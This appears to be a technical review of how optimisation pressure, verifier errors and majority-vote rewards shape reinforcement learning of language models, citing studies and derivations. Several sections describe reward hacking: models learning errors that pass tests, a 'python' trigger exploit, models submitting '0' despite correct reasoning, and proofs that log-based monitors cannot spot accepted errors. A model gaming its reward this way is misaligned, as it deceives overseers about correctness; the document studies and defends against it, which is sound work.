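The *cross-entropy method* is an older search procedure that Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s. It draws candidates from a probability distribution, keeps a fixed fraction with the best scores, such as the top 10%, and fits a new distribution to those. The lowest score among the kept candidates is the threshold, which rises as the candidates improve.

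Adding 100 points to every score would raise the threshold by 100 and leave the same candidates surviving. The method therefore passes the intervention test if pressure means the threshold, but not if it means the fraction removed. Braganza's simulated competition had the same ambiguity. If no scores tie, selecting the top 10% always applies a pressure of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, as measured by KL divergence.

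The score can level off even if the selection threshold rises in every round. Suppose the score increases in a straight line with one normally distributed parameter, and the program fits a new normal distribution to the top 10% each time. The first round raises the average by about 1.75 standard deviations but shrinks the standard deviation to 41% of its old value. Each round's gain is proportional to the remaining standard deviation, so each gain is 41% of the one before, and the total gain levels off at about three of the original standard deviations.

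With pass/fail scores, a small rise in the pass rate can abruptly increase the optimisation pressure. If the program keeps every candidate at or above the top-10% threshold, including ties, and 8% of candidates pass, the threshold is 0 and all candidates survive. If 12% pass, the threshold is 1 and only passing candidates survive. Raising the pass rate from 8% to 12% therefore takes λ from zero to infinity. Keeping exactly 10% and breaking ties at random would avoid this jump.

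The *one-fifth success rule* adjusts the size of changes instead of the strictness of selection. Ingo Rechenberg introduced it in the early 1970s for evolution strategies, which improve a design by making random changes and keeping those that help. The program makes larger changes if more than a fifth of recent ones were improvements, and smaller changes if fewer than a fifth were.

Adding 100 points to every score has no effect here either, because every comparison comes out the same. Moving to a better design usually makes further improvements rarer, so the program reduces its step size. On a long, even slope, however, about half of all random changes help no matter how large they are, so the rule keeps increasing the step size until the slope changes. On most problems, larger steps soon make improvements rarer, which stops the growth.

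### Filters that follow a timetable

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) raises its reward threshold on a planned schedule. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the model first generates new outputs to enlarge the dataset, then improves by training on that data with a learned reward. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes several successive improvement steps, each accepting only outputs whose reward exceeds a higher threshold than before.

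In this description, ReST sets its filter threshold according to the step number, so falsifying the average reward after one step would not change the next threshold.

Like a pass/fail filter, a given threshold selects less strongly as the model improves, as measured by KL divergence. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is one standard deviation above their average, about 16% of outputs pass, and the filtered data has a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the policy that produced it. If the average then rises by one standard deviation, half the outputs pass and the divergence falls to 0.7 nats. A planned threshold has to rise as fast as the scores to keep the selection equally strict.

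With pass/fail rewards, the threshold schedule has no effect, because every threshold between 0 and 1 accepts the same outputs. *Beyond Human Data* notes this when presenting its own version of the method, which also fine-tunes the original base model in each iteration, using data from the latest policy, to limit how far the model drifts.

### Rules that push back

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adjusted β during some of their training runs. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. The team therefore chose a target distance and changed β after each update:

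e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1e)

β rises when the policy is too far from the original model and falls when it is too close. The limits on e cap each change in β at 2% per update, so β takes at least about 35 updates to double. The controller therefore reacts slowly, but a single noisy measurement can't change β much.

The controller uses only the KL distance, so editing the recorded score has no effect on it. Replacing the policy with a higher-scoring one usually does, because a stronger tilt also increases the distance. With a reference pass rate of 1% and a target of 0.2 nats, a tilted policy that passes 10% of the time is 0.14 nats from the reference, and the controller lowers β by 2%. At a 20% pass rate, the distance is 0.43 nats and the controller raises β by 2%, so the higher score leads to weaker pressure, the opposite of an escalation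 loop.

An adaptive KL penalty can become strong enough to reduce the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) trained a model with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and an adaptive KL penalty that started at β = 0.05. The reward rose at first but began to drop partway through training, which the paper attributes to the penalty growing large enough to dominate the reward. Without a KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward but moved the model much further from the original.

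Anyone watching only the score can also miss a rise in pressure caused by a controller. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the KL distance is below its target and the controller lowers β at the maximum rate. The score and the pressure then rise together, but β would have fallen in the same way if the score had stayed flat while the distance remained small.

### Resetting the reference policy

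Resetting the reference policy makes successive tilts add up even if β is fixed. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) proves that, for a pass/fail reward without GRPO's normalisation, each round that is optimised exactly and followed by a reset adds 1/β to the log odds of passing.

With GRPO's normalisation, each round adds an amount to the log-odds of passing that depends on the pass rate. For β = 1 and an initial reference policy that passes 10% of the time, solving each round exactly and then resetting the reference to the current policy gives pass rates of 76%, 97% and 99.99%. Without the resets, the same settings lead to 45%. The resets follow a fixed schedule, but the amount added grows with the pass rate once it is above 50%.

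NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement-learning method, ProRL, resets the reference policy less often and partly in response to scores. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes its use on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team found that a fixed reference policy could eventually limit the model's improvement, because the KL penalty came to dominate training and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell significantly or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser.

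Falsifying the validation scores to show a steady rise would therefore have given the team less reason to reset the reference, and the total pressure would have stayed limited for longer. Resets add pressure when progress is poor, so the feedback is negative. The validation score isn't the reward the model trains on, although both measure success on similar tasks.

The first reset gives the clearest evidence that the method helps. Validation scores became unstable and began to fall near the end of the first run. The team reset the reference and continued with the same setup, and the scores improved again. Because the reset also restarted the optimiser, it isn't certain which change caused the improvement. Later resets are harder to interpret, since the team made two of them in a stage that also doubled the number of sampled answers per prompt from 16 to 32.

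The KL penalty in these runs was very small (β = 0.0001). Raising the pass rate from 1% to 100% by exact tilting requires 4.6 nats of KL divergence, which would reduce the reward by only 0.00046. If the penalty did dominate, then probably either the policy had drifted much further than it needed to pass the tests, or the reward had almost stopped producing useful updates. A reset then removes the penalty for all the accumulated drift, including any that came from learning to exploit the tests.

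## How success changes what a learner samples and learns next

In on-policy training, a model can learn from a success only if it produces one, so training reinforces successful behaviour more often as the model succeeds more often. This feedback can speed up learning, but it can also favour one skill over another, or reinforce errors that the grader accepts at the expense of correct answers.

### Growth equations for one prompt

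Suppose the pass rate p on a prompt depends on a single parameter z, the log odds of passing. A passing output raises z by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and a failing output leaves z unchanged. A share p of the samples pass, so the average update under plain policy gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). Under GRPO, it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). These are the multipliers σ² and σ from the comparison with Dr. GRPO.

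A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With many samples and small steps, the pass rate therefore grows in proportion to

plain policy gradient: p²(1 − p)²

GRPO: (p(1 − p))^1.5

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the GRPO equation with p as the probability of a wrong answer. Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the expression. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value at a pass rate of 1%.

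| Pass rate | Update to z, plain | Growth of p, plain | Update to z, GRPO | Growth of p, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 83 | 3 | 27 |
| 50% | 25 | 638 | 5 | 127 |
| 90% | 9 | 83 | 3 | 27 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pass rate p grows about 640 times faster at 50% than at 1% under plain policy gradient, and 127 times faster under GRPO. A factor of 25 would appear even with a constant push on z, because p responds more to z in the middle of its range. Feedback accounts for the remaining factor, 25 for plain policy gradient and 5 for GRPO, because more frequent successes produce larger updates.

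The feedback makes early learning much slower than later learning. Under constant optimisation pressure, a policy would take about as long to raise its success rate from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. The first stage takes 2.7 times as long as the second under GRPO, and seven times as long under plain policy gradient.

### Gradual training with a KL penalty

Above a pass rate of 50%, these updates shrink while the exact pressure in Mroueh's model rises, because the pressure describes an end point and the update only a step towards it. With a KL penalty, a single equation contains both. If λ is the tilt that the policy has reached so far, gradient ascent on GRPO's objective changes z at the rate

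dz/dt = βp(1 − p) · (Λ(p) − λ)

where Λ(p) is the exact pressure without the small constant ε. The factor βp(1 − p) sets how quickly training closes the gap between λ and Λ(p), and it falls to a ninth between pass rates of 90% and 99%. (This equation is a derivation, not one of Mroueh's results.)

Gradual training has the same fixed points as the exact model, but it can't jump past them. The earlier run that swung between 0.23% and 5.9% would climb to its fixed point at 0.86% and stay there. The run with β = 1 would still have its tipping point at 96.7%, but a policy just above that point would move away slowly.

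### Ray interference

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed how this feedback can delay learning when a system has several things to learn. They used a *contextual bandit*, a task in which the learner sees a context, picks one action and immediately receives its reward. In their version, each context has one right action, which earns 1, and every other action earns 0.

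The smallest version has two contexts and two actions. The policy has one parameter for each context and a third that both contexts share. The shared parameter makes the first action more likely everywhere, so it helps in the first context and hurts in the second. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two contexts, plain policy gradient gives

dp₁/dt = 2p₁²(1 − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)

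and the same equation with the subscripts swapped for p₂. The first term is the growth law for a single prompt. The second is the interference that comes through the shared parameter.

If a policy initially succeeds 5% of the time in one context and 20% in another, its success rate rises in the second and falls in the first, because updates for the second context are more frequent and outweigh those for the first. The interference disappears once the policy has mastered the second context, but by then it succeeds so rarely in the first that learning there has almost stopped. The total score plateaus until the policy eventually starts improving rapidly in the first context.

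Schaul and colleagues identify two conditions for these plateaus. Improvement at one part of the task must interfere with another, and learning progress must depend on current performance. They tested the conditions by removing one at a time. Using separate networks for each context, or a policy without the shared parameter, eliminated the interference. Choosing the training actions uniformly at random, or training directly on the right action with supervised learning, broke the link between performance and progress. Each of these changes made the effect disappear.

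Supervised learning works here because every training example contains the right action, however small the probability p that the policy would choose it. The average update is then proportional to 1 − p instead of p(1 − p), so the worst-performing skill gets the largest update.

In simulations that started from an average success rate of 10%, a fifth of the on-policy runs passed through a plateau where the total success rate grew by at most 0.00001 per unit of training time. With eight contexts, runs went through more plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The simulations used very small problems with a built-in conflict, so they don't show how often language models get stuck this way.

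GRPO should reduce the effect. Dividing each context's rewards by their standard deviation changes the equation to

dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁) · [2√(p₁(1 − p₁)) − √(p₂(1 − p₂))]

Under plain policy gradient, the weaker skill declines if its reward variance is less than half that of the stronger skill, whereas under GRPO it declines only if its variance is less than a quarter. At success rates of 5% and 20%, both skills therefore improve under GRPO, though the weaker one improves only slightly. This comparison extends the bandit equations and has not yet been tested experimentally.

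### Random verifier errors

So far, the tests have always been right. Rad and colleagues ask what happens when a verifier makes random mistakes. Its *true positive rate* is the fraction of correct answers that it accepts, and its *false positive rate* is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference between them is *Youden's index*:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

On average, a correct answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. GRPO divides this gap by σ, the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Writing c for the probability of a correct answer, the simplest version of the model gives

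dc/dt ∝ (J/σ) · c²(1 − c)²

If J is positive, correct answers become more common until they take over. If J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, and training moves the policy in no consistent direction. If J is negative, training drives correct answers out. Rad and colleagues summarise the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", meaning that the amount of noise changes how fast this happens but not where it ends, provided J keeps the same sign.

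They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. A test suite marked each program as passing or failing, and the training code then randomly flipped some of these results. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table shows average accuracy on 594 other problems. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%. The last column is calculated from the equation, assuming that every problem starts at the average accuracy.

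| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Final accuracy | Change in points | Predicted initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. The experiment doesn't establish that noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, because the runs all stopped after two passes through the data. Rad and colleagues say they can't settle this point.

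The two settings with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed. When accuracy is low, false positives add more variance to the rewards than false negatives do, so GRPO shrinks the useful signal more. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their results for late training, but those results imply the opposite difference, because the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² instead of 1/t when the verifier has no false negatives.

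The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts. Random flips alone should have changed accuracy at about a fifteenth of the clean run's initial speed. Rad and colleagues suggest that worsening models may write longer answers, which the training program cuts off and scores as zero even when they might have been correct. This would push J further below zero as training continued.

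Other studies give the theory mixed support. In one that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the theory predicts slower learning at that level, where J is 0.4.

Rad and colleagues also add a KL penalty, which stops the policy at a mixture of right and wrong answers. They state that this equilibrium is unique, but their equation can have three solutions. For example, take a perfect verifier, a reference success rate of 0.01% and a reward coefficient 50 times the penalty coefficient. The policy can then settle at 0.02% or 93.9%, with a tipping point at 0.76%. Starting from the reference, it stalls at 0.02% because its successes are too rare to overcome even a weak penalty. (Their penalty weakens less near 0%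 and 100% than the one in the earlier equation, so the fixed points differ from Mroueh's.)

### Competition among equally good answers

A language model may know several ways to solve a problem. Rad and colleagues group its outputs into *modes*, such as recurring solution methods, and give each mode its own adjustable log probability. Training then resembles natural selection. In the *replicator equation* from evolutionary theory, a type becomes more common when its fitness is above the population average. If yᵢ is the share of correct answers that use method i, and J is positive, then

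dyᵢ/dt ∝ yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

All correct methods earn the same reward, but a method's fitness here equals its share of correct answers. Suppose three methods account for 50%, 30% and 20% of correct answers. Average fitness is the sum of the squared shares, or 38%, so the most common method grows and the other two shrink. The most common method eventually takes over unless it starts exactly tied with another. Among wrong answers the effect is reversed, and the shares of different kinds of wrong answer become more even.

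The most common method comes to dominate because the policy samples it most often, and each sample raises that method's own parameter. An exact tilt would preserve the methods' proportions, so winner-take-all behaviour depends on how updates change the model. In a real language model, many parameters affect several methods at once, so the simple equation may not hold.

### Errors that pass every time

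A gap in a test suite causes systematic errors rather than random ones. If the tests never try an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists can pass every time. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, using a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. In their model, training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in continuous time.

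With pass rate p and error share q, the probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). Correctness rises as the verifier accepts more outputs, but falls as errors make up more of them. It falls overall when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

For example, suppose the pass rate is 80%, the error share is 30%, and the pass rate is rising by 2 percentage points per unit of time. The rising pass rate alone would add 1.4 points of correctness, so correctness falls if the error share rises by more than 1.75 points in the same time. Moya and colleagues prove that the reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of a run if and only if this inequality holds at some moment in the run.

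To find what drives q, they divide the outputs into correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected outputs (N). Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log probability of each group. The log odds of the error share, ln(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate

p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. When it is negative, that change favours correct answers over accepted errors as well.

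They call the second term *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it grows with the error share because errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how often they occur among accepted outputs. The error share rises when the sum of the two terms is positive.

Their simplest example has one prompt and one output in each group, with a separate adjustable log probability for each output. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the error share grows if it starts above 50% and shrinks if it starts below. Correct methods compete with each other in the same winner-take-all way. The table shows a run, calculated from their equations, that starts with 4% correct answers and 6% accepted errors.

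| Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Error share | Youden's index, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60% | 0.94 |
| 9.9% | 18.2% | 71.9% | 65% | 0.80 |
| 18.5% | 57.1% | 24.3% | 76% | 0.30 |
| 15.1% | 78.0% | 7.0% | 84% | 0.08 |
| 9.5% | 88.7% | 1.8% | 90% | 0.02 |

Correct answers peak at about 18.5% and then decline towards zero, while the pass rate keeps rising. If the run instead started with 6% correct answers and 4% errors, the correct answers would take over.

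Moya and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger contextual bandit with eight prompts and 48 responses per prompt. Leakage stayed near −1 and hack bias began at 4q, so the threshold for a growing error share was 25%. All runs started with a pass rate of two-thirds. With an initial error share of 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it fell from the start. A small neural network, which could learn its own representation of the responses, showed the same three patterns.

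The features of the rejected responses also affected the outcome. With the error share starting at 30%, the researchers changed only those features, which moved the initial leakage to +1 or −3. Correctness rose briefly and then fell at +1, but kept improving at −3. Two verifiers that accept the same errors can therefore have different effects, depending on what else the model tends to produce.

Moya and colleagues caution that their condition applies only at the current policy. The directions s_G, s_H and s_N change as the model learns, so an error share that is growing now may not keep growing. The feedback, in which a larger error share strengthens the hack bias, is clear only if these directions stay fixed.

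The error share feeds back on itself here, so this isn't automatically an escalation loop driven by the score. In the three-output example, raising the pass rate from 10% to 20% with the error share fixed would make the log odds of the error share change 1.8 times as fast. A higher score therefore speeds up the shift between correct answers and errors until the pass rate reaches 50%, but the error share determines the direction of that shift.

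### Why noise seems harmless in one model and not the other

Youden's index (J) is positive in every row of the table, yet correct answers eventually disappear. This does not contradict "rate, not fate" if that conclusion is limited to the errors that Rad and colleagues modelled. They assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If that chance is 20%, any particular wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.2, and a correct one receives more whenever J is positive. Under a fixed test suite, however, a particular wrong answer may pass every time and receive the same reward as a correct one.

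The average false positive rate doesn't show this difference. At the start of the run, the verifier accepts only 6% of wrong answers, because most of them are easy to reject. Training removes these easy cases and keeps the errors that pass, so by the last row the verifier accepts 98% of the remaining wrong answers. Rad and colleagues advise estimating J early in training, but here an early estimate would be 0.94 and give no warning of this rise.

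Their equation allows the error rates to change over time, with J setting the direction at each moment, but it also requires all wrong answers to pass equally often. It therefore doesn't fit the fourth row, where correct answers are already declining even though J is still positive. Treating accepted errors as separate modes with the same reward as correct answers would make the two models agree, since the most common accepted mode would come to dominate in both.

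Experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey support the distinction. When a faulty verifier rewarded any answer to an arithmetic task that contained the trigger "python", 0.6% of first attempts were correct, compared with 85.6% in clean training. A trigger that earned the reward only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers. The damage depended on the trigger's reward advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, so a trigger with a large advantage could do little harm if the model rarely used it at first.

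Gupta and Joshi consider the field's largest gap to be the lack of a corresponding theory for exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues fill part of this gap, although they analyse plain gradient ascent. For a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the whole update by a positive number, which changes the speed but not whether the error share rises. Across many prompts, the division changes their relative weights and could change the outcome.

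### Why verifier records can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a designer can't, in general, spot accepted errors from logs, even if the logs include every prompt, output, reward, gradient and parameter.

The proof compares two situations with the same model, verifier and random numbers. Every accepted output is correct in the first, while some are wrong in the second. The first prompt, output and reward are the same in both, so the first update is too. The next output then matches as well, and so on through the whole run. A monitor that uses only the record of the run must give the same answer in both situations, so it either misses the errors in the second or raises a false alarm in the first.

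Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't help to identify which ones. Swapping the labels "correct" and "accepted error" in the table leaves the pass rate and every update unchanged, but the run then ends with 88.7% correct answers instead of 9.5%. For any accepted output, a monitor with access only to the verifier's records will be wrong at least half of the time under one of the two labellings.

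Swapping which of a verifier's accepted outputs are labelled correct and which are labelled errors does not change its feedback. Any update that makes errors less likely under one labelling makes correct answers less likely under the other, so no training rule based only on that feedback can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. Adding a KL penalty does not remove this limit, because the penalty does not depend on which accepted outputs are right.

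These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but they don't rule out success on a particular task. A programmer who reads an accepted program and notices that it returns memorised answers is using knowledge of what the program should do. That knowledge excludes some labellings, so the proof no longer applies.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues add such knowledge through *audits*, which reveal whether selected accepted outputs are correct. In their bandit experiment, training the model to produce the audited errors less often initially made correct answers less likely too, because correct answers and errors share parameters.

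Their *projected audit correction* avoids this by removing the part of the correction that would slow the growth of the pass rate. Let g be the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest. The method splits h into a part along g and a part at right angles to it, h⊥, and changes the parameters in the direction

g − s · h⊥

where s sets the strength of the correction. Moving against h⊥ has no immediate effect on the pass rate. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct answers.

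The correction must still overcome the push from the verifier's rewards. If the audits cover all errors, the probability of errors falls when s‖h⊥‖² exceeds h · g. Moya and colleagues also bound the error share over a whole run. If the verifier's push on the log odds of the error share never exceeds D, the bound approaches D/(4sκ), where κ is the smallest value of ‖h⊥‖²/(pq) during the run. If h⊥ shrinks to zero, the correction stops working and the bound no longer limits the error share.

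A training program can audit only some of its accepted outputs and still get the right correction on average, provided it audits each one with a known probability and divides each audited error's contribution by that probability. Very sparse audits make the estimate noisy, though, so a single update could increase the errors. Errors in outputs that have no chance of an audit go undetected.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying it produced an accepted error. They first fine-tuned the model on 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with five random seeds.

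| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | one quarter | 95.2% |

GRPO alone passed the verifier 99.4% of the time, but about 98% of its accepted answers were wrong. The correction had a very large effect, even with only a quarter of accepted outputs audited. However, the researchers had taught the model the error beforehand, the error came from one simple shortcut, and the audits were always right. A coding model may find many unrelated flaws in its tests, including some that a human auditor would miss.

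How auditors choose outputs also matters. In the language-model experiment, the researchers chose accepted outputs to audit at random, so any of them could be chosen. In the neural bandit, they fixed the set of audited outputs before training. When that set covered only a small fraction of the errors, the final probability of errors remained high.

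## When the learner's own agreement is the reward

Verifiers and audits bring in information from outside the model. A designer who has neither can sample several answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. In subjects such as mathematics, answers that agree are more often right. The proxy score is the share of answers that match the most common one, and the true objective is accuracy.

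Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a reinforcement-learning method on this idea. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample several solutions to each question from the current policy.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that matches the label, and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the policy, so that the next round's votes come from a changed model.

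### How agreement strengthens itself

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the program takes three samples. An answer with a 60% chance of being sampled each time wins the majority vote 64.8% of the time. Each win makes that answer more likely, and once its chance reaches 80%, it wins 89.6% of the time.

The average push towards the leading answer also grows. Under plain policy gradient, with the group's average reward as the baseline, the log odds of an answer with share p change in proportion to

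p(1 − p) · (2p − 1)

With a fixed label, only the factor p(1 − p) would appear, and raising p from 60% to 80% would shrink the update by a third. With voted labels, the same rise doubles the update. Swapping in a more consistent model therefore makes the next update push harder, as an escalation loop requires. The strengthening stops at a share of about 79%, because after that too few dissenting answers remain to learn from. (This formula is a derivation, not a published result.)

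In the calculation, an answer that starts above 50% tends to take over, and one that starts below 50% tends to disappear, whether or not it is correct.

Taking more votes weakens this feedback. With 33 votes, an answer with a 60% share wins about 88% of the time, and one with an 80% share almost always wins. The label then barely changes as the leading answer's share grows, so training resembles training on a fixed label. The feedback matters mostly when the vote is close, or when learning from other questions changes which answer leads.

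In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) formally analyse training on a single question. Let y* be the answer the policy is most likely to give, and let the reward be 1 for the most common sampled answer and 0 for any other. They state that gradient ascent drives the probability of y* to 1, so if y* is wrong, training ends in reward hacking. Strictly, this requires training without a KL penalty, but the paper's objective includes one, which would keep that probability below 1.

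The proposition explains why a wrong majority can become permanent, but it doesn't predict a fall in accuracy. If a model answers 70 questions correctly 60% of the time and another 30 correctly 40% of the time, with two possible answers to each, its average accuracy is 54%. If its answers to each question converge on the initial majority answer, accuracy rises to 70% and stays there. Zhang and colleagues use the proposition to explain why performance collapses, but accuracy can fall below that level only if learning on one question changes the answers to others.

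### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining in mathematics, on three sets of problems. Each update used 16 problems, with 32 solutions per problem, and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001). For comparison, they also trained the model on true labels, and they tested both versions on competition problems outside the training sets.

On two of the sets, voted labels gave about the same peak accuracy as true labels. The third, DAPO, is harder and contains 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. Accuracy there at first rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy from true labels, and then fell sharply. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets also ended in collapse.

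As accuracy fell on DAPO, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward. Answering every question correctly does too, so the reward alone doesn't determine which of these a model will learn. The team's explanation is that repeating one answer is easier to learn than solving hard problems.

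Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar failure in Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it on 1,024 science questions, using 16 answers for each vote and eight of them for the update. Its performance improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions.

One of the two published examples is a question about how much sucrose a solution needs, and the other is about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both, the model reaches the correct result in its reasoning, 68.4 grams in the first and a formula in the second, but submits 0 as its final answer and earns the full reward. In these two cases, at least, the model could still work out the answer, and training had changed only what it submitted.

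In this study, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which also had extra pretraining in mathematics, improved without such a failure. Rahman and colleagues took a weaker model, Llama3.2-3B, pretrained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Majority voting then produced substantial gains, but it did not when the model was fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions.

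### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why majority voting often works as well as it does. The model uses the same parameters for all questions, and in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends mainly on whether they push the shared parameters in the same direction.

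For each question, the error is the difference between the gradient from the voted label and the gradient from the true label. Let B be the number of questions in a batch, w the fraction with a wrong majority, ρ_g the average alignment between two questions' true-label gradients, and ρₑ the average alignment between two errors, counting only the part at right angles to the true update. If errors and true gradients have the same typical size, the sideways part of the update has a length R relative to the true-label update, where

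R² = w · (1 + (wB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

As an example, suppose w = 30% and ρ_g = 0.022, a value the team measured on questions with correct majorities. If the errors have no common direction (ρₑ = 0), R is 0.21 for a batch of 256 and 0.07 for a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the true gradients, R is 0.35 and 0.31 for the same batch sizes, and no batch size brings it below 0.30.

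The team measured these quantities on five Qwen and Llama models before training. They compared updates by their *cosine*, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates was 1 within the margin of error on every model. The errors in Qwen3-4B-Base were no better aligned than the gradients from a random reward. In that model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and to a first approximation the full update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

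A second test compared two ways of corrupting true labels on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One flipped rewards at random, and the other flipped about the same fraction, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the cosine between each resulting update and the true-label update. Sampling error can push an estimated cosine slightly above 1.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
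|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the rule turned the update away from the true direction, but random flips did not. Moya and colleagues' systematic verifier errors differ from Rad and colleagues' random ones in the same way.

Cancellation also lets a model learn more than its initial votes contain. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 updates of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce. The single-question theory cannot explain this improvement because it treats each question in isolation.

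The match with true labels holds for individual updates but not for a whole run. Before training, the majority answer was correct on 74.7% of a standard set of 500 problems. After 20 updates, it was correct on 77.2% when the model was trained with voted labels and 84.5% when it was trained with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also tracked the errors over nine consecutive updates and found that these errors accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

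### When the errors stop cancelling

The runs that collapsed were longer than this one, and used smaller batches.

| Run | Questions per update | Questions seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 256 | 5,120 by the last evaluation | Still above its starting accuracy |
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO | 16 | 6,400 to 9,600 at the peak | Collapse after the peak |
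| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on science | 64 | about 32,000, with many repeats | Collapse |

Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction of the true gradients begins to dominate at about 37 to 50 questions per batch. A batch of 16 is smaller than that, but errors can also cancel across successive updates, and the estimate comes from a different model. Their run also ended after fewer questions than the DAPO run had used by its peak. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

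A likely route from cancelling errors to collapse is that the errors become more alike. At first, the wrong majority answers differ from question to question. If 0 happens to win on several questions, training on those labels makes 0 more likely on them and, through the shared parameters, on other questions too. It then wins more votes, and more of the errors reinforce the same answer. This would be an escalation loop across questions, but none of these studies tracked how similar the errors were over the course of a collapse.

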